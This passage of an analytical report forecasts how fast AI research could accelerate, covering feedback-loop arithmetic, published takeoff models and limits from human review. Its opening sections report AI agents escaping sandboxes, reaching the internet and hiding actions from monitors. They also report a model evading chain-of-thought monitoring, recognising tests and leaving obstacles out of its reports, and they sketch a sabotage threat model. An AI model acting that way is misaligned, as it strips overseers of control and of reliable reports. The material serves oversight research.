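All these rules assume that people can tell what the systems are doing. OpenAI has become faster at detecting breaches. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the September breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through the new system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September alert, because OpenAI built the system after studying the July incident.

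The evidence on containment is less reassuring. During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences, and the agents found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and said it had found no route that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", which does not rule out other routes.

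The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, also found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched every such flaw that affected its production safeguards, but neither reviewer has verified this. The company has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Chan and colleagues also cite incident reports from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, so the problem is not confined to OpenAI.

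Incidents will probably cause further delay. If each one delayed a company by two weeks, four a year would take up about 15 per cent of its time and reduce a pace of 1.9 to 1.6. A much worse incident could lead to a longer pause or a new law, which forecasters could not predict from an average of past pauses.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Monitors depend heavily on the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. If a model writes there that it intends to cheat, a person or another AI can catch it. OpenAI says its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and it wants the first shared threshold to focus on this problem.

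The November release continued the trend. In system card passages quoted by thezvi, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests and shows more signs of knowing when it is being tested. It is also more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. Thezvi expects chain-of-thought monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters most, but accepts that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

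Agents leaving obstacles out of their reports is less dramatic than an agent escaping, but it may affect the pace of research more. A reviewer who cannot trust an agent's report has to check the code and data behind it. If this extra checking lengthened review from one day to two, the maximum speedup in the ten-day cycle would drop from 5 times to 3.3 times. A company could avoid this slowdown by trusting the reports anyway, but its oversight would get worse.

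OpenAI's card describes how a model might alter evaluation results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Each contribution could look like ordinary work and cause no immediate harm, but if it got past automatic checks and human review, it could compromise the safety measures for later models. OpenAI presents this as a threat to prepare for, not as something it has observed.

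### Competition and lost expertise

Careful checking benefits everyone but puts only the company doing it at a disadvantage. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Pachocki has called for a slowdown, as Kahn reports, even as his company describes how quickly it is automating research.

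Companies can resist the pressure to move quickly. Several accepted delays in 2026 although no law required them to, and Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its six-week delay. Other news may explain the rise, but investors did not obviously punish the company for waiting. Companies will face a harder test if a rival takes a clear lead while they pause.

Expertise could decline less visibly. Chan and colleagues warn that as people take less part in the research, they lose the opportunity to notice problems and the knowledge to recognise them. A scientist who has mostly approved agents' summaries may not spot a suspicious result that one who has debugged hundreds of failed experiments would. Approval records would look the same for both, but the planted faults in the sample question could reveal the difference.

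### AI as a reviewer

AI can also speed up checking, which is the best reply to these worries. OpenAI already uses AI for monitoring. Probes look for patterns in a model's internal activity, reviewer models examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigating agents read the full record before deciding whether to alert a person. The agents that attacked OpenAI's defences in September also found flaws that people had missed.

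Faster review would raise the limit on the pace of research while keeping people in the cycle. If AI prepared the evidence so that a person could review a result in a quarter of a day instead of a whole day, and human decisions still took a day, research could go up to 8 times as fast instead of 5. The gain is real only if reviewers catch as many faults as before. A reviewing model that resembles the model it checks may miss the same faults, and Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem. A company could test whether people catch as many faults with AI help by planting the same faults in work they review with and without it.

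AI may speed up safety research too. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working on their own, found better solutions to a safety problem than human experts had. Anthropic has moved more than 100 additional employees, who can all use Claude, to alignment, security and related work. But the same models speed up capability research, so safety research keeps pace only if AI helps it at least as much. AI can help most easily where a computer can score the answer, as it can when an agent looks for security flaws. It is much harder to score whether a model would still behave well if it believed nobody was watching, especially since there are signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests.

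## Building the forecast: published models and a worked example

Uplift, the feedback loop, the supply of chips and human review all affect one another, so a numerical forecast has to include them in a single calculation. Three published models do this, but they define the start and end of a takeoff differently, so a "three-year takeoff" refers to a different event in each.

### Davidson's model: distance divided by speed

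Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, represents takeoff as a distance to cover at a certain speed. Takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earned for them in 2020, and ends when AI could automate all of them. "Readily" means that firms could profitably make the necessary changes within a year.

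Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20 per cent automation. Anything from 10 times to 100 million times seemed plausible to him, because the evidence conflicted. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggested a factor of about 100,000, while the link between brain size and ability in people and animals suggested about 100.

The speed depends on three things that multiply together:

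effective compute = quality of algorithms × computing per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

In Davidson's roughest calculation, AI gives no help and effective compute grows about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years.

AI's help shortens this. If AI automates half of all research tasks, people can spend twice as much time on each of the others, so output at least doubles. AI can also do far more of its half than people did, which raises output further until the remaining human tasks limit it. More generally, if AI automates a share x of the tasks, output rises by a factor between 1/(1 − x) and 1/(1 − x)³. For half the tasks the range is 2 to 8, and for three quarters it is 4 to 64. The exponent of 3 comes from Davidson's guess of two thirds for the elasticity of substitution, which measures how tightly the remaining tasks limit output.

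Physical limits slow progress in two ways. Once investors recognise what AI is worth, the largest training run's share of the world's AI chips can roughly triple every year until it reaches a cap. After that, spending on the run doubles about every three years. Software research also needs computing for experiments, which limits progress even when AI does all the cognitive work.

In a full simulation with Davidson's best guesses, takeoff lasted 12 years without AI's help and 5 years with it. He then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, runs the model, and repeats this many times. The median takeoff was 2.9 years, with a tenth of the runs below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5. The median is shorter than the best guess partly because some inputs constrain others. For example, if full automation turns out to need little compute, the distance to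 it can't be very long.

Davidson's dates now look too late. He assumed that algorithms would take 2.5 years to double in efficiency, whereas recent estimates have efficiency tripling every year. His settings put full automation at around 2040, but the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that the same model with newer data gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model's structure has held up better, and later models reuse much of it.

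A reviewer on the blog Astral Codex Ten worried more generally that the model, with 16 main parameters and about 50 others, has so many adjustable numbers that a forecaster may keep revising them until the answer matches prevailing opinion. The reviewer was less suspicious of the takeoff length than of the dates, since there was no prevailing opinion about length. The acceleration was also hard to remove, though it disappeared when the reviewer assumed that extra researchers barely helped or that bottlenecks dominated, or used a ready-made set of cautious values.

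Another difficulty is that nobody can observe when Davidson's three years start or end. His full *Takeoff speeds report* concedes that the share of tasks AI could automate is mostly not measurable today, so his forecast can't be scored the way a forecast in ECI points can.

### GATE: an economy that invests in AI

Davidson set the growth of spending by hand. In *GATE*, Epoch AI's model, spending depends on how much AI is worth to the economy. Its first module turns investment into effective compute, the second uses that compute to automate tasks, and the third calculates how much the economy grows and how much of the gain goes back into AI.

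Partial automation therefore matters well before AI can do everything, because each newly automated group of tasks raises output and helps pay for the next training run. The adjustment cost on new chips and other capital is the main thing that slows this process. The model's outputs are mostly economic, such as growth and investment under different scenarios. Under its median settings, artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do almost everything) arrives in 2034.

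Like Davidson, Epoch AI estimated the compute needed for full automation by comparison with the human brain. The AI Futures Project thinks trends in benchmark scores are now better evidence. It also points out that neither Davidson nor *GATE* claims to model progress after full automation well. *GATE* is therefore more useful for judging whether revenue can keep paying for chips than how fast research inside one company might go.

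### The AI Futures Model: coding first, then taste

The AI Futures Project models the research itself and divides takeoff into stages. An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher also has research taste as good as the best human researcher's, so it can replace the whole research staff. In the last stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence or runs short of compute.

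The model's inputs include growth in compute and staff, how quickly AI improves at coding and at research taste, and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. To handle partial automation, the model combines human coders and AI agents into one quantity of coding labour, which rises as AI becomes able to do more of the tasks. Faster coding helps less and less because a company has limited compute for experiments, but better taste keeps helping because it lets researchers learn more from each experiment.

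The original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how capable an automated coder would have to be. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises this choice. The model has 33 parameters, compared with 8 in METR's alternative. One of the 33, which controls whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, can move the automated coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. A 21-year swing from one poorly known number is a serious weakness, though a simpler model can leave out something important.

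The AI Futures Project has since reduced that weakness. Its delayed second-quarter update for 2026 adds two other ways to date the automated coder, based on company revenue and on coding uplift. The uplift method has a simple version that needs only three numbers:

months until automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, put present uplift at 2, the uplift of an automated coder at 20, and the doubling time of "uplift minus 1" at 5 months. "Uplift minus 1" therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes about 21 months. If present uplift were only 1.2, it would take 33 months. If present uplift were 2 but the doubling time were 3.5 months, as Anthropic's staff surveys suggest after a correction, it would take 15 months.

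All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the values for each method. They tried not to look at the results first, but they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards what they already believed.

The models produce probability distributions. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and later revisions were small. The December 2025 model, with Eli Lifland's parameter values, gave a 26 per cent chance of getting from automated coder to superintelligence within a year and a 43 per cent chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips. The 2026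 update, however, makes very fast takeoffs less likely because it simulates the training run through which an improvement reaches the next model.

### Why the last stretch takes 18 months

Gan allows 18 months between an automated coder and AI that beats top experts, using the AI Futures Project's estimate. The project's researchers expect such a short gap for several reasons.

An automated coder speeds up research as soon as a company starts using it. An earlier model, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), assumed that it would make coding about 100 times as fast but algorithmic progress only 5 times as fast, because people would still choose the experiments and wait for them to finish. By the time AI matched the best researchers, algorithmic progress would be 25 times as fast. Getting from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher would take people alone about four years,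 but with AI's help it would take about four months.

The newer model is less aggressive. With Lifland's median values, better research taste alone would not produce a runaway, because each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20 per cent longer than the one before. In 38 per cent of simulations, the doublings get faster. In the others, a short takeoff requires growing compute as well as better AI.

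Gan takes the 18 months as given and builds a simplified path to fit. On that path, AI at the end makes research ten times as fast as AI at the start would with the same compute. Compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The table gives illustrative calculations of how long the period would last if some of these assumptions changed.

| Assumption | Length |
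|---|---|
| Research stays at its starting speed | 81 months |
| AI improves, but compute stays fixed | 32 months |
| Compute grows, but AI's help stays fixed | 30 months |
| Both, as in the fitted path | 18 months |
| Both, but compute doubles only once a year | 22 months |
| Both, but AI's improvement makes research only 3 times as fast | 23 months |
| Both, but research starts at half the speed | 27 months |

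Either source of acceleration alone shortens the forecast from almost seven years to about two and a half, and both together shorten it to one and a half. Changing any one assumption in the last three rows adds less than a year, because most of the progress comes at the end, when research is fastest. After 12 of the 18 months, the company has made only 29 per cent of the total progress, so an outside observer could reasonably conclude that the forecast had failed even though it was on track.

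The estimate of research taste is the weakest part of the forecast. The AI Futures Project made it more optimistic after preliminary results from P-Zero Research suggested that Claude Opus 5 is about level with human experts. Those results come from tasks with verifiable answers, where AI tends to do best. The project also states that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so pauses, waiting periods and slow human review would all lengthen the 18 months.

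### A five-year forecast, as an illustration

A much smaller model can show how the parts fit together. It uses the formula from the analysis of the feedback loop:

pace = pace from outside inputs / (1 − L)

If AI accounts for 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR measured at Anthropic, it raises the pace to 1.72 times the old one, so L starts at about 0.42. The forecast leaves out the other 20 per cent, which may have been a one-off gain.

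Suppose people, chips and money would produce 15 ECI points a year without AI's help. Suppose also that each generation of models helps more than the last, so L rises by 0.1 a year. In year four (2030 if year one is 2027), shortages of power and capital halve the growth of outside inputs. The last two columns repeat the calculation with L rising by 0.2 a year.

| Year | Points a year from outside inputs | L, rising by 0.1 | Total pace | L, rising by 0.2 | Total pace |
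|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0.42 | 26 | 0.42 | 26 |
| 2 | 15 | 0.52 | 31 | 0.62 | 39 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.62 | 39 | 0.82 | 83 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 0.72 | 27 | 1.02 | Formula fails |
| 5 | 7.5 | 0.82 | 42 | 1.22 | Formula fails |

On the slower path, the pace stays between 1.7 and 2.8 times the baseline of 15 points a year. The score rises by 165 points over five years, compared with 75 at the baseline pace. The shortage in year four cuts progress by about a third, even though AI is helping more than ever. By year five, the stronger loop has made up the loss.

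The second path differs only in how fast L rises. By year three the pace is 5.5 times the baseline, and in year four L passes 1. The formula then gives a meaningless result, minus 375 points, because there is no longer a steady pace for progress to settle at. The halving of outside inputs doesn't prevent this, since L doesn't depend on them in this model. Progress would keep accelerating until something weakened the loop itself, such as a shortage of experiments.

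The table assumes that the pace settles at its new level immediately each year, which overstates how quickly research adjusts. With the delay included, and λ and β both still at 1, the slower path becomes 26, 29, 35, 31 and 33 points. The pace climbs later and falls less in year four, and the five-year total drops from 165 to about 153. The faster path reaches 32 points in year two and 57 in year three, instead of 39 and 83. The delay postpones the runaway but doesn't prevent it, since the faster path still reaches about 180 points in year four, above the sample question's upper limit of 150.

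The choice of 15 points matters even more. Epoch AI measured that pace for the best models from all companies, and it already includes AI's contribution. If the whole frontier is still moving at 15 points a year with an L of 0.42, outside inputs supply only 8.7 of those points. The forecast then becomes 15, 18, 23, 16 and 24 points a year, and only years three and five pass the 22.5 points that the sample question requires. The AI Futures Project found a similar fault in its own model, which had treated today's rate of progress as if people were producing it without AI, and corrected it in the 2026 update. The higher figures in the table apply to a company that would make 15 points a year without AI, and they may be too high for the industry.

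### Putting ranges on the inputs

A single path doesn't show how likely it is, so the forecaster replaces each number with a range, as Davidson did. The ranges below are illustrative.

| Input | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| L in year one | 0.2 to 0.6 | Spans most of the estimates for today's loop |
| Yearly rise in L | 0 to 0.2 | Nobody has measured it |
| Outside inputs from year four | Unchanged or halved, equally likely | Later limits on chips, power and money are uncertain |

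Every value within a range is equally likely. A computer draws one value for each input, calculates the pace in year five, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. A run counts as slow if the pace is below 22.5 points a year, and as a runaway if the pace is above 150 or L has reached 1. All other runs are moderate.

In one draw, L might start at 0.25 and rise by 0.02 a year while inputs are halved. By year five L is 0.33 and the pace is 11 points, which is slow. In another, L might start at 0.45 and rise by 0.08 a year with inputs unchanged, which brings it to 0.77 and gives a moderate pace of 65 points. If L starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.15 a year, it reaches 1.1, and the result is a runaway whatever happens to the inputs.

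The probability of each outcome is the share of runs that end in it. These ranges are simple enough to calculate the shares exactly, and the first row below gives them.

| Assumptions | Slow | Moderate | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges as above | 18% | 48% | 34% |
| L rises by at most 0.1 a year | 35% | 63% | 2% |
| The stronger L is at the start, the faster it rises | 25% | 35% | 40% |

The second row changes only the top of one range, and the probability of a runaway falls from about one in three to one in fifty. A moderate forecast and an explosive one can therefore disagree almost entirely because they assume different yearly rises in L, and there is hardly any evidence for what that rise should be. A forecaster who publishes 34 per cent without showing the range for the rise in L has hidden the most important assumption. All three runaway figures are somewhat too high because they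 come from the formula for a settled pace.

Some influences are hard to write into a formula. One forecaster at the AI Futures Project handles them by adjusting the simulated results. In each run he draws a maximum takeoff length of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, because AI would probably speed up chip-making if takeoff dragged on. In a quarter of the runs he also sets a minimum of six months, to allow for research steps that must happen in sequence and are missing from the model.

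The same method could represent oversight. In the ten-day research cycle, one full day of human review limited overall progress to about 4.8 times its old pace, or 72 points a year. A forecaster who thinks companies have a 60 per cent chance of keeping that review could apply that limit in 60 per cent of the runs. Any runaway takeoffs among them would become moderate, and readers could see how much the forecast depends on companies keeping human review.

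### Errors that change the answer

Forecasters can easily count compute twice. The trend of 15 ECI points a year already includes growth in training compute, which accounts for nearly 9 of those points at the earlier growth rates. Adding a separate allowance for bigger training runs gives almost 24 points a year, enough to pass the lower limit for a moderate takeoff without any acceleration.

Staff reports are unreliable as direct measurements of uplift. If the 12-fold productivity that Anthropic's employees reported in October replaces Kokotajlo's 2 in the three-number formula, the automated coder arrives in 4 months instead of 21. The AI Futures Project instead uses such surveys to estimate how fast uplift is growing, which is safer as long as employees' exaggeration stays about the same.

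Many simple forecasts also keep the strength of the loop fixed. With L at 0.42 throughout, the five-year example gives a total of 103 points instead of 165, and no run could become a runaway. Fixing L is reasonable for a forecast of a year or so, but over five years it rules out the outcome people most want to know about. Assuming that L must keep rising is no safer, since the research tasks that are easiest to automate may be automated first.

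A subtler error is to draw every input independently when some of them move together. The third row of the table shows that if laboratories where AI already helps a lot are also those where its help grows fastest, both extremes become more likely and the moderate course drops from 48 to 35 per cent. The AI Futures Model similarly links how quickly AI improves at coding to how quickly it improves at research taste. This is partly why its simulations tend to have faster takeoffs when coding is automated early. Kokotajlo isn't sure this pattern is right, because a later takeoff would start with far more chips already installed, which might make it faster.

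Funding also links outside inputs to L, because investors are more likely to keep paying for data centres if AI progress is visibly speeding up. Outside inputs are therefore less likely to halve in runs where L is high. Sampling the two independently produces too many futures in which AI is close to running its own research but investors have stopped financing new data centres.

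## Whether an intermediate pace can last

In the five-year example, progress ran away by year four when L rose by 0.2 a year, but stayed moderate when it rose by 0.1. Many people who accept that AI now gives research a moderate speedup expect something like the faster path. They think the present pace will soon give way to a faster one.

### Why the middle might be short

Equal steps in automation bring larger and larger gains. If AI does a quarter of researchers' work, they have a third more time for the rest. If it does half, they have twice as much time for what remains, and if it does nine tenths, ten times as much. AI may therefore help modestly for years and then enormously within months.

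By this simple arithmetic, AI makes people 1.5 to 10 times as productive when it does 33 to 90 per cent of the work. The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing early in 2026 to about a quarter by August. If it kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would go from 33 to 90 per cent in about 14 months. Zvi quotes a similar extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and the research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

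L rises as each new model automates more, and the rise has a greater effect the closer L is to 1. METR warned of a significant risk of even faster acceleration because it had observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish summarised METR as saying that the pace could "by default" accelerate further.

Competition then pushes companies to drop the steps that people still do. Once machines finish their part of a project in hours, human decisions and reviews take up most of the time, so a company gains most by cutting them. Companies could agree to keep these steps, but not everyone supports restraint. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed with it.

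Cotra concludes that if acceleration compounds, meaning that the pace keeps doubling in less and less time, what she calls a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. This depends heavily on whether acceleration does compound. The scores of Anthropic's models show one increase in pace, which is too little to tell whether others will follow.

The 14-month calculation also treats all research work as equally hard to automate. The quarter of the work that Claude leads is presumably the easiest. If each further quarter took twice as long to automate as the last, AI would need about five years to get from 33 to 90 per cent.

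### Growth spurts and ceilings

Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and that this will cause "growth spurts". Suppose training needs two processes and AI can improve only one of them. Their computing costs add:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, A₁ is the efficiency of the process that AI can't improve, and A₂ is the efficiency of the process it can. Efficiency is the inverse of the compute needed, so each fraction is an amount of compute. In the illustrative table, both processes start out needing half a unit.

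| Efficiency of the process AI improves | Total compute needed | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from a further 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 1 | 1 | 0.5% |
| 3 times | 0.67 | 1.5 | 0.25% |
| 10 times | 0.55 | 1.8 | 0.09% |
| 100 times | 0.505 | 1.98 | 0.01% |

Overall efficiency can at most double, however much AI improves its half. L shrinks in proportion to the last column. If L started at 1.2, strong enough for the loop to sustain itself, it would fall to 0.6 after a threefold improvement and to about 0.2 after a tenfold one. The acceleration would then die out unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

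A single process can also have little room to improve. A kernel is a small program that does a model's basic arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50 per cent of the greatest possible efficiency, its efficiency can at most double. But other methods have much more room. For example, the training time needed to match GPT-2 has fallen 700-fold.

These limits could produce a lasting intermediate pace if spurts overlap. AI might speed up one component until little was left to gain, then another, and outsiders would see fairly steady progress at a higher rate than before. But a spurt could end the moderate period if it produced a model good enough to work on the process that had been limiting overall progress.

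### Apples within reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain in another way why AI's contributions might fade. They compare an AI agent improving an algorithm to a robot that picks apples alongside a person. The robot is faster and cheaper, but it can reach only the lower branches. In slightly simplified notation:

apples left = h × e^(−P − M) + (1 − h) × e^(−P)

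Here h is the share of apples within the robot's reach. P is the amount of work the person does multiplied by how quickly the person finds apples, and M is the same product for the robot. The person's work reduces both terms, but the robot's reduces only the first.

If h is 0.4, a robot working alone leaves 60 per cent of the apples on the tree however long it runs. A second identical robot would only speed up the picking. Cunningham and Shetty estimate that in March 2026 an agent could improve a well-studied algorithm by about as much as a professional could in a week to a month. Running the agent twice would not double that improvement.

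A company should therefore use agents until they pick no more apples per dollar than people do, and then go back to people. Human work then removes the same percentage of the remaining apples as it did before. Progress jumps with each new model and then returns to its earlier rate. If models arrive often and each brings a similar jump, the average pace stays above the human one but doesn't keep accelerating.

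Several examples from early 2026 fit this pattern. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, let an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 of them helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by around 11 per cent. In the NanoGPT competition, two improvements made with AI's help saved roughly 1.2 and 0.9 per cent of training time, whereas Muon, a training method that people devised, had saved 21 per cent.

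That comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because Muon arrived in 2024, when a run still took about half an hour and there was more time to save than there is now, with runs at 1.4 minutes. The examples also predate the models Anthropic was using by October.

Cunningham and Shetty also consider what happens if the robot eats the apples and grows. If one extra point of reach exposes enough apples to raise the next robot's reach by 0.8 points, the gains shrink with every generation and add up to a total of five points, including the first. If the figure is 1.2, each robot gains more than the last, and progress accelerates without human help. The outcome depends on how many apples hang just above the robot's present reach, which nobody has measured. That number could also vary with height, so progress could speed up in a dense part of the tree and stall in a sparse one.

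They suspect that agents will find few easy improvements left in pretraining, because testing a change at full scale takes a lot of time and compute. Agents may do better at getting better results from finished models, for example by improving prompts, because each attempt takes little compute.

The model's main weakness is that it counts only what agents do by themselves. At Anthropic, most of the speed-up came from AI helping people, and that help could also let people reach the higher branches faster. The model therefore gives a good reason to expect limits on autonomous research, but a weaker one to expect Anthropic's overall pace to fall back.

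### Progress on tasks that are easy to check

What AI can do seems to depend partly on how easily a computer can check the result. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. A computer can score an optimised algorithm immediately, so such work could drive a narrow acceleration in which broader abilities improve more slowly.

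Their condition for a broad acceleration allows for this difference. Suppose each 1 per cent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of further improvements by 1.2 per cent, which is enough for efficiency to keep accelerating, but also makes efficiency 0.3 per cent less effective at improving broad abilities. Subtracting 0.3 from 1.2 leaves 0.9, below the required 1, so broad abilities don't accelerate.

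People would then still have to do the research tasks that need broad abilities, such as deciding whether a surprising result matters. This could keep them in the research cycle for years. That period would end sooner if the narrow systems found a way for models to keep learning while in use, because those models could pick up skills that no automatic test covers.

### The comparison with chip design

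Computer chips have helped engineers design better chips for decades. The result was steady exponential growth, in which the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for roughly half a century and the doubling time did not keep shrinking.

This took more researchers as well as better tools. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom and three other economists calculated that doubling chip density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In this report's terms, chip design had a loop strength below 1, and growth in outside inputs sustained its progress.

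This is evidence that a technology can contribute to its own improvement for a long time without exploding. But chip design differs from AI research in two ways that affect the forecast. Design software took over much of the layout and checking, but engineers still decided what to build. AI may eventually take over those decisions too, which would raise L in a way that design software could not. Each new generation of chips also needed new manufacturing equipment, so a faster design could not reach customers within days, whereas a company can start using a better algorithm on the chips it already has.

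The inputs also grew at very different rates. Research effort on chips rose 18-fold over four decades, or about 7 per cent a year, which an industry can keep up for a long time. AI companies' research effort has been tripling every year, so it grows 18-fold in less than three years, and they can't sustain that for decades. If their feedback loop got no stronger, their progress would eventually slow down, whereas chip progress didn't for half a century.

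### The slower view

Some people expect bottlenecks to keep appearing as fast as companies can remove them. Data might be one. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Better filtering of training text brings a gain only once, so companies must keep finding other ways to improve their data. Local opposition is another bottleneck, and it stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

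Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a broader version of the slower view in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Improving the method can't make all of these steps happen quickly.

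Surveys support them on the economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three.

The argument applies less well inside an AI company, for the reason Davidson gave when he made an exception for AI research. Slow adoption elsewhere could still constrain research by limiting the revenue that pays for chips. So far it hasn't, since frontier companies' revenue has been growing several-fold a year.

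Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. To improve, a model needs something else to supply a signal that separates good results from bad ones in place of human judgement. Automatic checks can supply this signal for code and mathematics, and companies train their models heavily on such tasks. Salvaggio argues that success on them doesn't show that models are gaining the other abilities they would need to improve themselves exponentially.

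He also warns that many copies of one model will tend towards the same ideas, and compares a closed loop of such agents to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. The comparison works only if nothing new enters the loop, and an agent that runs a program or an experiment can learn something new from the result. The point about signals is stronger, because nobody has an automatic check for good judgement in research.

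Salvaggio cites an experiment that tested such judgement. The experimenters gave AI agents research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents designed and ran their own studies, and the human researchers graded the work. The agents managed the engineering, but they didn't take feedback or change course when an approach was clearly failing.

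Kirgis and colleagues' experiment consisted of only two case studies, and better models have come out since. Salvaggio anticipates the reply that future models will do better. Even if we accept his evidence, it mainly counts against full automation. A model that can't run a project alone may still make the person running it twice as fast. If people must keep supplying the judgement, a moderate takeoff is likely to last longer.

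### What the November 2026 findings change

METR's report on Anthropic supports the argument that an intermediate pace is unstable. A whole company roughly doubled its pace, AI was probably the main cause, and METR saw nothing that would prevent further progress within a year. But the report describes people working with AI assistants, which is only the first step of the argument. It contains little public evidence that L is rising, and METR had low confidence in its finding about bottlenecks.

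The findings are also compatible with a growth spurt. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning at Anthropic could be one of them. A spurt should fade as the easy gains run out. The scores up to October 2026 show no sign of this, but they cover only about a year. The scores also don't rule out narrow progress, because, as Infobae notes, Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to verify. Salvaggio adds that METR does not report which kinds of tests it used.

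The company-wide doubling is some evidence against the slower view that human bottlenecks would absorb nearly all of AI's help. It doesn't affect Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about the economy, because METR studied how fast one company's models improve, not how fast other firms adopt them.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that planners revise the assumptions behind slower scenarios when, for example, AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research or can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself. Language models, under human direction, drafted most of that report for the think tank RAND. If Claude's share of Anthropic's research kept growing at its early 2026 rate, it would pass one half in the first few months of 2027. Passing that threshold would be a good reason to measure L again,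 but it wouldn't show that a runaway has begun, because a company can automate half its research without moving much faster.

### Years or months

How long a moderate takeoff lasts depends mainly on how fast L rises. If METR's estimates put L at 0.42 today, it must rise by 0.48, to 0.90, before the pace reaches ten times the old one, the upper limit used in the sample question. The table assumes that outside inputs keep growing as before, and leaves out the delay before the pace settles.

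| Yearly rise in L | Time until the pace is ten times the old one |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.8 years |
| 0.2 | 2.4 years |
| 0.5 | 1 year |
| 1 | 6 months |

A constant L doesn't guarantee a lasting moderate pace either. When L is 0.42, progress runs at 1.72 times the old pace, and it would drop below the lower limit of 1.5 if outside inputs slowed by 13 per cent. If outside inputs slowed by 15 per cent every year, L would have to rise from 0.42 to 0.74 over five years to hold the pace at 1.72. Nothing ensures that L rises exactly fast enough to offset the slowdown, so a steady multiple of the old pace would be a coincidence, while a pace that varies between 1.5 and 10 times the old one would depend much less on chance.

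An intermediate pace could last for years if each model's own discoveries level off soon after its release and AI stays weak at work that is hard to check. People would then still be needed to choose experiments and judge results. Dependence on large experiments would help keep the pace moderate, because a company could not speed them up without more chips. Rules that make companies wait before using a new model in research would also help, as long as competitors follow them.

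The intermediate pace could last only months if AI came to choose and judge experiments as well as the best researchers, and if small experiments reliably showed what would work in large models. AI would then supply nearly all the research effort, and whether progress kept accelerating would depend on whether r, the returns to research, was above 1. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. If r were below 1, progress would eventually slow, but the moderate takeoff might already have ended because people no longer directed the research.

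## Testing the forecast against other forecasters and new results

The forecaster supplies the simulation's most important assumption, the yearly rise in the loop strength L, so running the simulation can't test it. But the forecaster can compare the result with what other people expect and revise the forecast as new measurements arrive.

### A pilot survey from 2025

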